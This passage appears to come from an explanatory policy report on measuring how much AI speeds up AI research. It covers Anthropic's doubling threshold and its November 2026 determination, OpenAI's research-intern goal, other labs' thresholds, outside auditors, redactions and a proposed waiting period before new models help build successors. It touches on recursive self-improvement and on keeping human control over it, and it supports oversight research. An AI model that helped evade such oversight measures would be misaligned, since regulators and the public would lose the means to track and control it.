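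A small amount of human checking can also make an automated benchmark more informative. METR found in March 2026 that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. If that holds for a model with a score of 80%, about 40% of its attempts would be good enough to merge. Repeating the check with each new model would show whether scores were rising faster than the quality of the work, as we would expect if developers were training their models for the benchmark.

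Disagreement between measures can help to locate a problem:

- If test scores rise but staff don't use AI more, the tests may be unrealistic or the company may be slow to adopt the model.
- If AI use and code rise but experiments and models don't improve faster, the extra work may be wasteful, short of computing power or too recent to have had an effect. OpenAI's flat count of experiments in late 2026 is a case like this.
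- If staff report large gains but a trial finds none, they may be misjudging their speed, or the trial may cover different tasks or older tools.
- If models improve faster but staff report little uplift, more computing power or better training methods are more likely causes than AI.

Agreement between measures is most convincing when they have different weaknesses. Ten surveys could all give estimates that are too high for the same reason, but a survey and a timed task are less likely to share an error. METR has also looked for acceleration in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Acceleration shows up late in such records, but they don't depend on what a company's staff believe or what the company is willing to publish.

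More data won't necessarily make people agree. Toner and colleagues found that people who expect rapid progress and people who expect a plateau can both explain away contrary evidence. The first group can call a slow month a temporary bottleneck, and the second can say that AI has automated only the easy tasks. Evaluators could reduce this problem by writing down in advance which combination of results would change their minds.

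## What happens when a measure triggers a company's or government's rules?

Once a rule depends on a measure of acceleration, the company that produces the figure has a reason to keep it below the rule's limit, since crossing the limit may bring tighter security, a delayed release or questions from officials. But a high figure helps to attract investors and researchers. A company can respond to both pressures by telling investors that AI has transformed its research while reporting a formal estimate just under the limit.

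When METR estimated Anthropic's pace, its results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate depending on the analysis, and Brinsa notes that METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Someone who wanted a figure below 2 could find a defensible method that produces one, without lying.

### The wording of Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra sums up the version that took effect in July 2026 in two conditions:

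- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The cause is plausibly AI's automation of the research, and not faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

SiliconANGLE quotes a shorter version from Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*: "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates".

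The choice of baseline makes a large difference. On Epoch AI's public index, the record rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterward. A company gaining 25 points a year would be improving at three times the earlier rate but only 1.6 times the later one. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest earlier rate, which makes the threshold harder to cross. This leaves fewer choices to make after the results are known, though someone still has to decide when AI began to contribute much.

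The second condition is less clear. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace was about 1.9 times the old one and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. On those figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.7 times. The policy as Cotra describes it seems to count the whole speed-up as long as AI is a plausible cause, but a company could defend a stricter reading that counts only AI's share, which would still be below the limit.

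The policy covers what Anthropic expects as well as what it observes, so the company can act before a doubling shows up in finished models. This partly makes up for the delay in measuring the pace of progress. But outsiders can't check what the company expects, so they have to trust the company to disclose it.

### From "not yet" to "met" in four months

Anthropic's August report covered its models up to July 15, 2026. The judgements in the table come from Anthropic, METR and Cotra. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's November statements.

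| Date in 2026 | Who | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | AI doesn't yet speed up research by a factor of 2 |
| Early November | Anthropic's amended share prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR | The July models had plausibly crossed it |
| November 6 | Cotra | Anthropic seems to have crossed it already |
| November 9 | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, but the assessment is uncertain |
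| November 10 | Anthropic's second prospectus amendment | The company has met it |

In its public August report, Anthropic said it was less confident than before that it was below the threshold, but it did not give its central estimate, which was just under 2.

The policy, at least in Cotra's summary, doesn't specify how sure Anthropic has to be. Suppose a company's best estimate is 1.9, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.3. The chance that the true figure is above 2 is then 37%. A rule to act when the best estimate reaches 2 would not yet require the company to do anything, while a rule to act when there is a 10% chance of a doubling would have required action when the estimate reached about 1.6.

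The lower standard of proof makes more sense here. METR calls this an early-warning threshold, and agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. Announcing an early warning a few months too soon does little harm compared with losing those months of preparation.

Cotra based her conclusion on METR's assessment and the wording of the policy. METR's estimate is uncertain, and the true pace could be closer to 1.3 times the old one, so the data alone don't establish a doubling. But the policy requires only that Anthropic observe or expect a doubling and that AI be a plausible cause, and both conditions favour Cotra's reading. Four days after her post, Anthropic disclosed that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold".

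Anthropic explained that it had relied on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner points out that this is compatible with its statement a day earlier that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold. But it is odd to ask whether a single model has doubled the pace of research, because the pace depends on everything a company does. Ten models could together double the pace even if each sped research up only slightly and none met the threshold by itself.

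### A model that barely moves the index

The same August report described an internal model, Model 2, whose apparent lead depends heavily on the choice of measure. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the model seemed more powerful than Anthropic's best public one, and Anthropic didn't intend to release it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* compares two of its results. On Anthropic's capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5.

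Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't bother to give it many general skills. If so, a company that judges acceleration by a general index could overlook the models that speed up its research most. A rule that applies only to released models would not cover Model 2. Bodkin and colleagues raise this objection to requirements that depend on public deployment.

Mowshowitz also doubts that companies will follow their thresholds literally. If a company crosses one in a way that seems harmless, Mowshowitz expects it to rewrite the threshold or find a reason to ignore the crossing. If a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, the company will probably act anyway. The measurement would then matter less than the company's judgement. Mowshowitz would like companies to honour thresholds even when they seem unimportant, but accepts that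 companies that could never loosen a rule would have to make it lax from the start.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI had a reason to want a high figure, because in autumn 2025 it had announced a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. It uses "research intern" to mean a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI declared that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements".

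This definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed or how much help it may have. The longest tasks that OpenAI discussed in the text of its announcement take a person four to eight hours, and people had intervened in over half of those that agents completed successfully. By October, agents completed 35% of such tasks without help. A reader could use these figures to justify calling the agents interns, since human interns need help too, or to argue that they weren't yet reliable enough for work lasting several days. OpenAI set the goal, defined it and judged the result, so it had little reason to decide a doubtful case against itself.

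OpenAI's goal didn't directly target acceleration, because it concerned what AI could do and could have been reached without research getting any faster. But a public deadline gives staff a reason to make agents better at research and to use them more. That improvement seems to have been real, so the main problem is that the company was pursuing it, not that the goal made measurements misleading. This may still worry people who want a warning of rapid automation, since the company was trying to bring it about.

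OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It could make success easier to judge by publishing the tasks and the required success rate well before then, and letting an outsider decide whether it had succeeded. The deadline also makes it harder for OpenAI to put off deciding whether to pursue rapid recursive self-improvement. OpenAI writes that this isn't necessarily something it should pursue, and that whether to proceed must depend on keeping human control.

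### Other companies' limits

OpenAI's thresholds in the table come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's come from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company and threshold | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
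| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates |
| Anthropic | Progress is twice as fast, plausibly because of AI |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or brings a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can fully automate the work of any team improving AI at Google, at a similar cost |

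OpenAI's High threshold concerns researchers' labor, while Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. If giving every researcher an assistant doubles labor, then on Cotra's simple assumptions algorithms improve about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress is about 1.2 times as fast. OpenAI could therefore reach its High threshold long before the pace of progress doubles, and its Critical threshold long after.

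Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold does not specify a number. Its October finding of no significant acceleration might mean that research was going 1.1 or 1.5 times as fast. Checking whether each company has crossed its own threshold is therefore a poor way to compare companies.

Bodkin and colleagues ask what value of any automation metric indicates too much risk. They write that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed levels at which its published figures would trigger limits. Anthropic's doubling is a partial answer, but it applies only to the pace of progress. The company also publishes the share of research that Claude leads, for example, but hasn't set a limit on it.

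Choosing the level that triggers a rule is difficult. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but participants doubted that anyone could define an effective red line for it. One argued that the more concrete the line is, the less it has to do with the intelligence explosion people are worried about.

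Bodkin and colleagues would test whether staff still understand the research, rather than limit its speed. In their proposed comprehension audits, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as a change in how the company trains its models, and the people responsible must explain it without help from AI. If nobody on the team understands a key part well enough, the team must stop developing that part and hold back any release that depends on it until they fix the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses permission to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases.

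Audits of this kind should be hard to spoil by preparing for them, because the auditors want people to study the work. But a lab could go four times as fast and still pass every audit if its staff kept up. Auditors would also have to decide how much understanding is enough, which could be as hard to agree on as a limit on speed.

### Methods fixed in advance and several measures at once

A company can limit its freedom by fixing the method before it sees the data. For a doubling threshold, it must choose the index, the baseline years, how to date unreleased models and how sure it must be before it acts. A fixed method can become outdated, as METR's task suite did when models passed most of the tasks. An outside assessor could approve any changes, so that the company doesn't switch methods just as it nears the threshold.

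Using several measures makes any one of them less decisive. Suppose a company has three. Each signals a real doubling 90% of the time, but also gives a false alarm 20% of the time when there is none. If their errors are independent, the results depend on how many signals the rule requires:

| The company acts on | Real doublings caught | False alarms | Real doublings caught if it holds one measure down |
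|---|---|---|---|
| Any one signal | 99.9% | 49% | 99% |
| At least two signals | 97% | 10% | 81% |
| All three signals | 73% | 1% | None |

Requiring two of the three signals seems a good compromise as long as the company reports honestly. If the company can keep one measure low, the rule will miss about a fifth of real doublings instead of 3%. If the rule requires all three signals, the company can avoid ever having to act by holding down just one measure. In practice, the measures' errors overlap, so extra measures would help less than they do in these calculations.

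### What outside assessors may see and publish

An outside assessor can check whether a company followed its method, but the terms of access limit what the assessor can learn and tell readers. METR reviewed the August report twice, under quite different terms.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact anything. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after its comments. But a company with this right could veto every critical review, and the published ones could then all be accurate and still give much too favourable a picture.

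METR's November review of the section on automated research had better terms, which let METR state whether redactions had affected its findings. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, METR stated that no further redactions had been important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. That statement lets readers rely on the published evidence much more than they can in the case of Anthropic's acceleration, where most of the best evidence is missing.

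According to Brinsa, METR thought the redactions in its acceleration assessment left readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic could also refuse individual requests for information, and METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Existing standards for outside assessors vary in how much access they require. Bodkin and colleagues describe AEF-1, a voluntary checklist that covers evaluators' independence and their access to AI systems and documents. It doesn't require access to the development process or the people who build the systems, so an evaluator could meet it without seeing most of the evidence about acceleration. Brundage and colleagues have proposed four levels of assurance. From the second level up, auditors would have deep access for months and could interview staff, roughly as METR did at Anthropic. Hadfield and Clark want governments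 to require AI companies to submit to government-licensed private regulators.

A company's own governance can also allow outside review without ensuring that it happens. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its board, could have asked for an external review of the August report but had not.

### What companies have to report

In September, OpenAI argued that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. It promised to keep publishing even without such a requirement. Some existing laws cover part of this. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A summary could discuss faster research, but the law doesn't require a figure for how much AI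 speeds it up.

Anthropic's prospectus shows that laws unrelated to AI can matter too. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States can be liable if it misleads investors about important risks. Anthropic therefore had more reason to be candid about the threshold than a company without public investors would.

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They agreed to this under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. The companies have to choose their auditors at least a month before minimum standards for their internal controls are due.

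An audit of internal controls may reveal little about the pace of research. Anthropic and OpenAI hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. Bodkin and colleagues point out that certification tests whether management processes exist, not whether the staff understand what they are building. The new auditors could similarly confirm that a company has a procedure for estimating acceleration but not check the estimate itself.

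Officials could also ask for the evidence directly. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should ask for METR's full assessment. A subpoena might produce one very informative document, whereas the regular confidential reports that Chan and colleagues propose would show a trend. Officials might not act on what they read in either case, and a government that wants its companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals might even be pleased by a high figure.

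### A waiting period instead of a threshold

Some rules don't need an estimate of acceleration. In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed principles for AI legislation and listed voluntary steps the company was taking, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that one of them is a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve the next one. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

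Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company finishes a new model every four months, 14 days is about 12% of that time, and 90 days is about 75%. The company could keep using its older models during the wait, so it would lose only the advantage of the new one. Inspectors would need to establish when the company finished the model and when staff began using it for research, which is much easier than establishing whether research has doubled in speed. The company could still try to avoid the wait by describing a new model as an update to an old one.

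Limits like these may hurt business less than companies fear. Parekh notes that Anthropic's share price rose by about 8% in early trading on the news. But that is only one morning's trading, and a 14-day restriction is mild, so investors might react differently to a three-month wait.

### The case for keeping figures private

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. The second reason matters even to people who care only about safety, because if research is already moving too fast for safety work to keep up, publishing ways to speed it up makes the problem worse. Rivals might also spend more on agents after seeing a high figure, even if it didn't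 reveal any methods.

The argument is much stronger for methods than for totals. Competitors would have gained little from reading "roughly two" in August instead of "not yet by a factor of 2", but they could gain a lot from learning which parts of training AI has improved most. Those details are also commercially valuable to Anthropic, so outsiders can't tell whether it redacted a passage for safety or for profit.

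A company could publish its totals immediately and the details a year later, when competitors may have discovered the same methods. However, people need the details to judge whether the totals are right, and a year is a long time to wait when Anthropic went from "not yet" to "met" in less than four months. An auditor could read the details immediately and publish an independent total, but only if the company could not veto or redact it.
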